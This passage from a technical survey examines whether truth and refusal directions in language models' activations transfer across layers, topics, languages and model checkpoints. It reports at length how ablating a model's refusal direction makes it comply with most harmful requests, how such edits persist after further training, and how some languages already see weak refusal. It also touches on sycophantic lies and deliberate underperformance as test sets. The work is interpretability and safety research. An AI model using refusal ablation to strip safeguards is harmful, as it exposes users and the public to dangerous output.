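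For other concepts, steering at one layer may not be enough. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with a probe's weights at one layer changed the activations there, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. Steering at a range of layers changed the output. An intervention at one layer may therefore fail even when the direction is correct, because later layers undo it.

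### The best layer for reading and the best for intervening

Many studies choose a layer by how well a probe works there. *EmoRSS* (2026), which tries to reduce needless refusals of emotional requests, uses the layer where a probe best separates refusal from compliance. *COSMIC* (2025) compares harmful and harmless activations at every layer and uses the 10% of layers where they are least similar. Neither method tests whether a change at the chosen layer or layers still affects the answer.

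Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested reading and steering emotions separately in three models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on sound or images recognised emotion in text best at the last of its 28 layers. The researchers used a separate classifier to estimate the probability of joy in the model's text. Adding a joy vector at the last layer raised the average probability by 0.02, no more than a random vector did, while adding joy vectors at four layers between 10 and 22 raised it by 0.55. They describe this as a 26-fold gap, but the comparison changes the number of layers as well as their depth. Adding the vector at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

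In the three models, the best layer for probing lay between 0.29 and 1.00 of the depth, and the best layer for steering lay between 0.48 and 0.74. Wang, Dang and colleagues recommend this middle-to-late band for steering other models. For refusal, using the band would be a poor substitute for sweeping the layers, because five of the 13 vectors in the table above come from outside it.

Late layers have a disadvantage for intervention because little computation remains for a change to influence. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a refusal's opening word begins to rise around layer 11, close to the layers that the refusal vectors for this model and its predecessor come from.

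*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) detects a behaviour at a single layer but steers at five neighbouring layers, because no single layer accounts for the whole effect. It chooses the five by their combined effect on the output.

### When a new estimate is necessary

To read truth, researchers need a new estimate of the direction when they move between layers on different sides of the change in the middle of the network. For example, a direction from layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B is unsuitable at layer 20. A new estimate is not enough if the layer is too early, because a probe trained on affirmative statements at layer 7 will still label true negated statements false and false ones true. The researcher has to use a later layer or add negated statements to the training data, but the general direction is weak at layer 7 even with those statements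 added. A change of token or prompt can also require a new estimate at the same layer, since the direction at a statement's full stop may be nearly perpendicular to the one where an answer is due.

For simple facts, re-estimating the direction at each late layer probably brings only a modest improvement. Sadeghi and Becker found that probe accuracy changed little from three-eighths of the depth upwards. In all three of their models, the AUROC at the layer they used was within 0.006 of the best layer's for every concept they checked. However, they trained new directions at each layer, so their results show that the choice of late layer matters little, but don't show that one direction works at all late layers. Poulis and colleagues' late-layer probes in Llama-3.1-8B were similar, which suggests that a probe could be reused across those layers, but they scored each probe only at its own layer.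 A direct test would take a probe from one late layer and measure its AUROC at the others, including on negated statements.

Researchers who steer at a different layer should at least adjust the vector's length, since the difference between the class means can grow or shrink with depth even if its direction stays the same. Ablating refusal requires only one good vector per model, rather than one per layer, but finding it still takes a sweep. The sweep is quick. A single run over the examples yields activations at every layer, and Arditi and colleagues needed about five minutes to compute and test all candidates for models with up to 14 billion parameters, and about an hour for the largest.

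## One direction tested on new topics, tasks and languages

Even at a well-chosen layer, a direction can fail on inputs unlike those used to find it. Many truth probes fail on negated statements and harder tasks, and researchers have also tested them on new subjects, question formats and kinds of lie. Tests of refusal directions have mainly changed the language of the request. The model's parameters stay fixed in all these experiments, so a failure can't come from a change of coordinates. The model may use a different direction for the new inputs, the original estimate may have been poor, or the direction may have captured something that accompanied truth or refusal only in the first dataset.

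### Training on many datasets

Liu and colleagues first showed that a probe trained on a single dataset can transfer badly. In LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a logistic probe trained on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. The probe had apparently learned something specific to TruthfulQA. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave about 63% accuracy on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets.

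They then collected 49 datasets and grouped them into 17 tasks. They trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on the other eight datasets, which cover short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. Average accuracy on these unseen tasks was 69% for a logistic probe and 70% for difference-in-means, compared with 65% for asking the model. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

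The "universal truthfulness hyperplane" in the paper's title is a boundary shared across datasets. Liu and colleagues trained new probes for Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, and the difference-in-means probes scored 77% and 74% respectively on the unseen tasks. Asking the 13B model instead of using a probe gave 73%.

The main probes take the outputs of selected attention heads in several layers, joined into one long vector, so they also don't correspond to one direction in the residual stream. Probes on the residual stream were at least three percentage points less accurate. GPT models wrote many of the wrong answers, so a probe could partly detect their style. On one set of news summaries, the logistic probe's accuracy rose from 64% to 90% when the training data included that set, which suggests the set contains strong cues of its own.

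### Whether the model's own answer is correct

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, but they studied a different property, whether the model's own answer was correct. They had the model answer each question, used a language model to judge the answer against a reference, and trained a probe to predict that judgment from the activation at the end of the answer. A model may represent its wrong answer as true, and the probe can then identify the error only by detecting something else, such as uncertainty. Signs of uncertainty could differ between arithmetic and biology even if the model represented truth the same way in both.

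The study used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and transferred poorly. The probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions were an exception, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and good transfer. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59.

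"Orthogonal" is a loose description of these results. Random vectors with this model's 3,584 coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.017, so a cosine of 0.3 would be far above chance. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower cosines between directions from school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA. In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, most pairs had a cosine below 0.17 and none exceeded 0.31.

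Azizian and colleagues also trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh. These did much worse than probes trained on the seventh task itself. Even the best weighted combination of the six single-task probes, fitted with labelled examples from the seventh task, still did worse. But six imperfect vectors span very little of a 3,584-dimensional space, so the model could still have a shared direction that none of them captured well.

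When probes trained on six tasks were used to filter answers on a seventh, they accepted an average of 34% of the wrong answers and 52% of the correct ones. The most cautious method of setting the threshold cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 9%, but it also cut the share of correct answers accepted to 24%.

A probe trained on all seven tasks together performed nearly as well as the single-task probes, as did one made by adding up the weights of the seven separate probes. This is weak evidence of a shared direction, because a single probe can combine unrelated directions. Suppose true and false statements differ only in the first coordinate for geography, only in the second for arithmetic, and only in the third for law. A probe with weights (1, 1, 0) classifies geography and arithmetic perfectly, although the two share no direction, and does no better than chance on law.

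To show that tasks share a direction, researchers have to test on a task left out of training. Both research teams did this, and both found that including the target task in training helped. In Liu and colleagues' study, it raised the logistic probe's average accuracy from 69% to 79%. Their probes still transferred fairly well without it, perhaps because they were trained on 41 datasets, though the difference in labels could also explain this.

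### Five types of truth and several kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile these findings by proposing that a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work in every domain to ones that work in a single domain. A probe trained on one domain would then pick up a mixture of these directions.

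They collected statements of five types:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as inferences from "if A then B"
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's novel
- ethical, which judge whether a described action is wrong.

The researchers used Google's Gemini model to generate the first four sets, with about 1,200 statements each, and removed poor examples by hand. The ethical set has 4,000 examples from an existing collection.

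They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lies, the model first answers a science or mathematics question, then sees it again with a biography of an expert who prefers a different answer, and switches to the expert's answer. In the matching honest cases, the expert prefers the model's original answer. For the "expectation-inverted" set, they tell the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the instruction and counts as a lie. They also used three tests from earlier work, which cover insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play.

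The main experiments used layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and averaged activations over the model's reply:

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | New examples from the same set | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| One of the five types of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
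| Expectation-inverted lies | The five types of truth | About 0.28 |
| All sets together | Each set | Close to the best single-set probe |

The low value of 0.28 comes partly from the labels. True statements count as lies in the expectation-inverted set, so a probe that follows literal truth learns it with the wrong sign. Reversing the sign turns 0.28 into 0.72, so the probe seems to follow literal truth to some extent, and the two kinds of data may still have something in common.

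Sycophantic lies are also hard to interpret because an expert's opinion is a good reason to change one's mind, so some of the switched answers may not be lies. The 70B model switched its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it was less confident. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly, and when they kept only confident answers. This makes persuasion a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

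The success of joint training proves that one direction can classify all the sets. Ying and colleagues also take it as proof that domain-general directions exist, but the training data included every set, so the direction could be a sum of unrelated parts, like (1, 1, 0) in the example above. They consider this possibility when discussing why their general direction steers poorly.

Chat training may further separate sycophantic lies from other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained separate probes in the base and chat versions of several models. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes for the four non-ethical types of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. Two Qwen models showed the same drop only when the researchers constrained the probe weights more strongly.

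### A cosine weighted by the data

Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine underestimates how similar two probes are. Their data vary mainly along fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions hardly affect its scores, but they count fully in the cosine. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

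cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Here w_A is the probe from the training domain and w_B is the test domain's own probe. For example, let w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Suppose the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that the probes are nearly opposite. The weighted version is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because almost all the variation in both probes' scores comes from the first coordinate.

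Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is less surprising because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The test domain's own probe ranks nearly every example correctly, so another probe whose scores closely follow it must also do well. Calculating the weighted cosine requires labelled examples from the test domain to train w_B, and a researcher with those examples could measure transfer directly.

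The result is still a reason not to infer from a low cosine similarity that two directions represent different concepts. But the problem that Azizian and colleagues found remains, because they measured the poor transfer directly as well as the angles.

### General and specific directions

To look for directions that varied in generality, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and the next few also worked across many domains. After removing these and several directions shared by smaller groups of domains, they trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in most others.

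In another experiment, the researchers erased all linear information about one type of truth and retrained the probes. The probes for other types still worked perfectly in their own domains but no longer transferred to some of the others. Overlapping groups of domains therefore share some information. The directions specific to one domain are harder to interpret, because accidental cues in a dataset would also produce a direction that works only on that dataset.

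The steering experiment used Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions. For each question, the researchers subtracted the log-probability of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name, from that of the correct answer. Steering with domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. Steering with the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7%.

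These effects are too small to support firm conclusions about how models use truth directions. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the test also favoured directions from factual datasets. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one. Steering mostly strengthened correct answers that the model already ranked first and rarely changed which answer ranked first.

### Altered wording

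A probe may also fail on new text because the model no longer separates true statements from false ones in that text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested for this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) by training a new probe after every change to the text. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo series.

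In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for simple statements had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original text. When the text was altered with typing errors or changes to punctuation or word order, performance fell as the text became less predictable to the model. Translation lowered performance more, even though the translated text was no less predictable. Negation had almost no effect on a nonlinear probe trained on negated statements. Haller and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures on negation came from the probes rather than the model's representations.

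They also conclude that the model's knowledge is brittle, which is harder to establish. The decline was just as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in their original wording, but it may have misunderstood the altered versions. Its explicit judgements of whether statements were true also got worse, which fits this explanation. Either way, a better estimate of the old direction could not fully restore performance, because even a probe trained on the altered text did worse.

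### One refusal direction in 14 languages

Translation disrupts refusal directions less. Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages, including Arabic, Chinese, German, Thai and Yoruba. They estimated directions for each language after discarding harmful requests that the model was unlikely to refuse. They tested each direction on 572 further harmful requests and translated the answers back into English for an automatic classifier.

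Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance in every language that the models normally handled safely. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai also worked. In Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, removing any one of them brought compliance close to or above 90% in the other languages. Adding the English, German or Thai direction reduced compliance to nearly zero in most languages.

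Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 2% in English. In Gemma, adding the English refusal direction lowered compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%, whereas compliance in most other languages fell to zero. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model already refuses reliably.

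The refusal directions from different languages were roughly parallel, which explains why they transfer. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker safety of some languages to poorer separation between harmful and harmless requests along this common direction. But separation as they measured it can't be the whole explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B, English scored 0.50, Yoruba 0.32 and German only 0.22, yet the model complied with less than 4% of harmful requests in German.

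### Weak refusal in Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba alone couldn't show what happens when the direction itself comes from a language with weak refusals. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the procedure with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with after she removed each direction:

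| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The high values for Bashkir and Tajik requests are misleading, because the model complied with most of them before any intervention. Ivanova therefore calculates how much of the remaining room for an increase each direction used:

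Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For the English direction on Bashkir requests, Δ is (0.977 − 0.879)/(1 − 0.879) = 0.81. Δ is 0 for the Tajik direction on Tajik requests and −1.30 for the Bashkir direction on Bashkir requests, where compliance fell.

Ivanova's explanation is that weak refusal in a language gives a direction "too weak or noisy" to control refusal anywhere. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that r is the true refusal direction in every language, and that the difference-in-means in one language is s r plus sampling noise of length L. In a space with thousands of dimensions the noise is almost perpendicular to r, so the estimate has a cosine with r of about

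c = s / √(s² + L²)

If harmful and harmless requests differ strongly along r, with s = 4L, then c = 0.97. If they barely differ, with s = L/4, then c = 0.24. By the 1 − c² rule for ablation, removing the second estimate leaves 94% of the component along r. That estimate would therefore fail in every language, including the one it was computed from, even though the model uses the same direction in all of them.

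The asymmetry in the table supports this account. Removing the English refusal direction worked in Bashkir and Tajik, while removing the directions found in those two languages did not work even there. If Bashkir and Tajik had refusal directions of their own, the results should have been the reverse. The evidence is limited, because the model originally refused only about 70 requests in Bashkir and 45 in Tajik.

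Noise doesn't explain all of these results. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, so it must contain much of the refusal signal. Ivanova's statement that such directions fail on every target is therefore too strong. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir by 16 percentage points, which suggests that this direction contains some other signal.

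The choice of layer is a possible alternative explanation. The English direction came from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it. The Bashkir and English directions were most alike around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik and English directions at about layers 20 to 25. A direction from a different layer might therefore work better. Translation errors could also have weakened the estimates, particularly in Bashkir, where Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian and Turkish.

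### Working out why a transfer failed

A failed transfer from domain A to domain B is not enough to show that the model represents them differently. The explanations predict different results in further tests:

| Explanation | Expected result | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Poor estimate in A | The direction also fails on new examples from A, or changes when researchers repeat the estimate with other examples | Refusal in Bashkir and Tajik |
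| Confound in A | The direction works on ordinary examples from A but fails where the confound and the concept disagree | Truth probes from TruthfulQA |
| No usable signal in B | A probe trained on B also does poorly | Statements with many typing errors |
| Different concepts | Good, stable directions exist in both domains, and varied training without B doesn't help on B | Correctness of answers across tasks |

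Repeating the estimate is the easiest way to measure noise. If two independent estimates in domain A have a cosine of q_A, and two in domain B have a cosine of q_B, then noise shrinks the cosine between A and B by a factor of about √(q_A q_B). If that factor is near 1, noise can't explain a low cosine between the domains. Joad and colleagues passed this test for different kinds of refusal in Gemma. Ivanova's confidence intervals don't measure this noise, because she resampled the model's answers and not the requests used to estimate each direction.

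A direction estimated from domain A can be stable and still track a confound. If it fails on domain B, the best test for this is to train a new direction on many varied domains, leaving B out completely. If the new direction works on B, the domains share a usable signal, and the original direction failed because it contained too much that was specific to A. Liu and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. If the new direction also fails, the training domains may have been too few or too similar, so failure is weaker evidence than success. Joint training that includes B can't identify what the probe has learned, but matched examples that vary truth and the suspected confound independently can.

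Success on an unseen domain shows only that the two domains share information that can be read out. In the language studies of refusal, the English direction also changed the model's behaviour, even in languages where the direction estimated from that language failed. By contrast, Ying and colleagues' general truth direction shifted answers only slightly, and the wrong way.

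## The same vector reused unchanged in another checkpoint

A base model and the chat model trained from it probably share coordinates, so researchers can copy a vector from one to the other unchanged and test its effect. Truth vectors from a base model work about as well in its chat version as vectors computed there. But refusal vectors from a base model often fail in the chat version, although refusal vectors from a chat model can work in the base model.

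### Truth vectors before and after chat training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. To study truth directions, they used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and the official chat version ("Instruct") of each. They also included a version of the Llama base model that a different group had trained only on example answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In each checkpoint, they computed a difference-in-means vector between true and false statements, at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. They show the cosine similarities between the Llama vectors in a heatmap and describe them as high, but give no figures in the text.

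They then computed vectors from five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. The table compares the chat model's own vector with the one copied from the base model, both applied to the chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The steering effect is how far the vector moved the model towards complete certainty in the opposite verdict, as a fraction of the full distance.

| Test statements | Accuracy, own vector | Accuracy, base vector | Steering, own vector | Steering, base vector |
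|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 88% | 90% |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 84% | 81% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 71% | 72% |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 79% | 83% |
| Element symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 73% | 77% |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 62% | 66% |

The results were similar in the SFT model and in Mistral's chat version, where the base vector was at most 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the model's own. Across all three chat-trained models, the base vector steered slightly better than the model's own in 16 of 18 comparisons. Du and colleagues add the difference-in-means at its full length, so the base vector could steer better because it is slightly longer rather than because it points in a better direction.

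None of the six sets consists of negated statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, the general and polarity-dependent truth directions are about equally strong at layer 12, so the copied vector was probably a mixture of the two. The experiment shows that the vector survives chat training, but doesn't test the general direction separately. Du and colleagues left out an SFT version of Mistral because it did no better than guessing on these statements. The vector may survive for plain facts but not for other falsehoods, since Ying and colleagues found that chat training can weaken the link between factual truth and sycophantic lies.

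### Refusal vectors from base to chat

For refusal, Du and colleagues followed Arditi and colleagues' procedure on the three Llama checkpoints and the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B. They describe the cosine similarity between the Llama base model's vector and those of the two chat-trained Llama models as very low. The table gives the percentage of requests refused. Without any intervention, the chat-trained models refused at most 3% of harmless requests.

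| Vector copied from | Used in | Harmful, no change | Harmful, own vector removed | Harmful, copied vector removed | Harmless, own vector added | Harmless, copied vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | Llama SFT | 99 | 79 | 99 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama base | Llama Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 100 | 8 |
| Llama SFT | Llama Instruct | 98 | 1 | 36 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen base | Qwen chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 68 | 27 |
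| Gemma base | Gemma chat | 98 | 0 | 87 | 75 | 9 |

The base vectors clearly fail in Llama Instruct and Gemma. In Qwen, however, ablating the base vector achieved almost 90% of the reduction that ablating the chat model's own vector did. Du and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that neither the Qwen nor the Gemma base vector can be used to intervene successfully. Adding the Qwen base vector had much less effect, possibly because the vector is short, and a vector's length doesn't affect ablation.

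The results for the Llama SFT model are harder to interpret. It still refused 79% of harmful requests after its own vector was removed, so the base vector's failure there is weak evidence that the direction changed. Adding the base vector made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model it came from. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is more inclined to refuse and that later preference training reduced this tendency in Instruct. But Meta did not build Instruct from this SFT model, so the difference can't be attributed to one extra stage of training.

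Copying the vector from the SFT model to Instruct tests transfer between two chat models that different developers trained from the same base. The copied vector induced refusal almost as well as Instruct's own, but Instruct still refused 36% of harmful requests when it was removed. One would expect this if the two vectors were similar but not parallel, because adding enough of the copied vector can make up for the difference in direction, while removing it leaves part of Instruct's own vector in place.

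The low cosine in the Llama family may partly reflect differences in the token positions the vectors came from. The selection procedure chose layer 11 in all three checkpoints, but it chose a different token in each: the fourth from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model and the last in Instruct. The base model was also given an improvised template instead of Meta's official one. Token positions can mix harmfulness and refusal in different proportions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. In Qwen and Gemma, the vectors came from the same layer and the last token in both checkpoints, but the base vector still failed in Gemma, so differences in position can't explain every failure.

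A comparison at one layer may also be unrepresentative of other layers. *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, a rough write-up on LessWrong, examines vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy and power-seeking in the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. The cosine similarity between the two models' vectors began near 1 in the earliest layers and then fell, though for some behaviours it rose again to about 0.9 around layer 11.

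### Refusal in base models

Arditi and colleagues had already found signs that chat training doesn't create the refusal direction from nothing. They measured base-model activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests along the refusal direction of the corresponding chat model. In the four models they show, the activations differed along that direction between harmful and harmless requests. They did not intervene in the base models, so those models may have represented harmfulness along this direction without using it to refuse.

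In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) first gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of these requests and about 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% of the harmful requests. The researchers then copied each chat model's refusal vector into its base model.

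In Qwen and Gemma, adding either the chat model's vector or the base model's own vector raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%, and removing either one nearly eliminated them. LLaMA 1 gave less consistent results. Adding either vector caused refusals, but with the base vector the model often said it didn't understand or couldn't help. Removing either vector hardly changed the base model's refusal rate. In Vicuna, the chat model trained from LLaMA 1, only removing Vicuna's own vector reduced refusals.

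Commenters on the post questioned whether Qwen and Gemma are pure base models. The technical report for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, says that its developers used earlier Qwen models to help produce its training data, which also included instructions. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its training data. A chat vector should transfer more easily to a base model trained on chat-like text. LLaMA 1's training data predate ChatGPT's release, so copied ChatGPT refusals are unlikely to explain its behaviour.

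Refusal rates in base models also depend heavily on the prompt. Kissane and colleagues report that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests after a plain "User" and "Assistant" prompt. With Vicuna's introduction, it refused all of them, often by claiming it lacked the ability. That introduction describes a helpful and polite assistant, which would plausibly refuse such requests.

### Why transfer can work one way and not the other

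Moving a vector from the base model to the chat model can have a different effect from moving one the other way, even though the cosine between the two vectors is the same in both cases. Suppose, as an invented example, that both models use one coordinate for the harmfulness of a request and another for refusal. The mean activations for harmful and harmless requests differ by (3, 1) in the base model, which seldom refuses, and by (3, 9) in the chat model. These two difference-in-means vectors have a cosine of 0.6.

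The chat vector works in the base model, but the base vector largely fails in the chat model, even though both models represent refusal along the same coordinate. Removing the base vector from the chat model changes its difference from (3, 9) to (−2.4, 7.2), which leaves 80% of the refusal signal. Removing the chat vector from the base model changes its difference from (3, 1) to (2.4, −0.8), so harmful requests no longer produce a positive refusal signal. Adding the chat vector to the base model raises the refusal coordinate by 9, while adding the base vector to the chat model raises it by only 1.

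In this example, the base vector fails because a model that seldom refuses gives a poor estimate of refusal. This explanation fits Llama-3.1-8B, whose base version refused only 21% of harmful requests. The vector also had little effect in the base model itself, where removing it lowered refusals only to 17%. When Du and colleagues write that "post-training changes the refusal direction", this may therefore mean mainly that the difference between harmful and harmless requests acquires a refusal component. Researchers could test this by comparing harmful requests that the base model refuses with harmful requests that it answers, then copying the resulting vector into the chat model. If that vector also failed, the case for a real change of direction would be much stronger.

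A copied vector can also fail because the receiving model doesn't respond to it. Du and colleagues copied whole activations between models judging factual statements. Copying from the base model to the chat-trained models almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that chat training keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones. The asymmetry is reversed for refusal, so older models can sometimes use newer vectors.

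The evidence for the refusal asymmetry comes from two studies. Du and colleagues only copied refusal vectors into chat-trained models, and they rely on Kissane and colleagues for results on copying the other way. Both studies cover Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, but only Kissane and colleagues tuned how strongly they added the vector. The ablation results are more comparable, and they show a clear asymmetry in Gemma and little in Qwen.

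### Further training after an edit

People who download a chat model often train it further, which could stop an earlier vector from working. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built refusal ablation into the parameters of five chat models and then trained them in two ways. The first was 1,024 steps of SFT on a general dataset in which about 0.1% of examples were refusals. The second was about 420 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model scores the model's answers. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

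| Model | Original | After ablation | Ablation, then SFT | Ablation, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |

On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect after SFT and 2% after RLHF. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to the training methods themselves, because the two procedures used different data and settings. The SFT data contained written refusals for the model to imitate, while the RLHF data contained only prompts, and harmful answers received low scores.

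Refusal might have returned because training restored what the edit had removed. To check, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the parameters write along the ablated direction d:

ρ = (|dᵀW_tuned| − |dᵀW_edited|) / (|dᵀW_original| − |dᵀW_edited|)

A value of 0 means the edit is intact, and 1 means the parameters write along d as strongly as they originally did. The average was 0.004. The small changes along d also had little similarity to the original pattern of weights, with an average cosine of 0.071. Glass and colleagues conclude that training works around the edit instead of reversing it.

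If so, ablating d again would not suppress the recovered refusals, and a new estimate would be needed. But ρ measures the size of weights, not the signal they carry, so it could understate the effect of a small change that responds only to harmful requests. A more direct test would be to remove d from the retrained model's activations and see whether refusals fall.

Glass and colleagues removed the direction fully from the Llama models but only weakened it in Qwen and SOLAR, the two models where refusal recovered most. The remaining signal might have helped refusal return. However, Qwen and SOLAR also lost most of a separate edit for shorter answers after SFT, while the Llama models kept it. That edit used the same method in all five models, so the difference in recovery may have more to do with the models than with the kind of ablation.

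These experiments don't show that ordinary fine-tuning moves the refusal direction in an unedited model. Because d was blocked, training on data with refusals favored another way of producing them, whereas an unedited model can still use d. Testing ordinary fine-tuning would require fine-tuning an unedited chat model and then removing its old refusal vector. Son and colleagues trained chat models further on refusals, but they estimated new directions in each version and compared the two kinds of refusal only within that version. This comparison could miss a shift, because the angle between two directions in one checkpoint can stay the same even if both have moved.

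Steering vectors can also help repair a fine-tuned model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes adding a steering vector within a safety-related part of the fine-tuned model's activation space. If the vector came from the model before fine-tuning, its effect on the fine-tuned model would need to be checked, for the reasons above.

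### Two unrelated models of equal width

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) copied a vector between two models with no common ancestor, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, while Llama writes one token after another. Activations in both models have 4,096 numbers, so a vector from one can be used unchanged in the other.

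In LLaDA itself, removing the vector at every layer, token and step lowered refusals of 100 harmful requests from 97% to 0%, and the share of answers that a separate classifier rated safe fell from 99% to 16%. When a vector estimated in English or Chinese was removed, LLaDA refused at most 3% of harmful requests in the other language. But removing the LLaDA vector from Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the same way produced no measurable change in refusals or safety ratings.

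These controls rule out a defective vector, but Shnaidman and colleagues do not report testing Llama's own vector alongside the copied one. Arditi and colleagues had already found that removing a direction in Llama-3 8B stops most refusals, and the LLaDA vector evidently does not point along that direction.

Shnaidman and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference in architecture. But the rotation argument gives reason to expect the same failure between any two separately trained models, even ones with identical architectures. Researchers could separate the effect of architecture from that of training history by copying a vector between two separately trained models that both generate one token at a time and have the same width.

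Models trained from different random starting parameters would give an even cleaner test, because their architecture and data can be identical. The Pythia training runs that Trott used are suitable for testing truth vectors, provided the models are large enough to judge simple statements. If copied vectors outperformed random ones there, that would suggest training favours particular coordinates more strongly than expected.

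### When to check a vector and when to estimate it again

| Change to the model | Truth vector | Refusal vector |
|---|---|---|
| From base to chat | Check, especially on negations and lies | Estimate again |
| From chat to base | Check | Check; copying worked in Qwen and Gemma |
| To another chat model from the same base | Check | Check for addition, estimate again for ablation |
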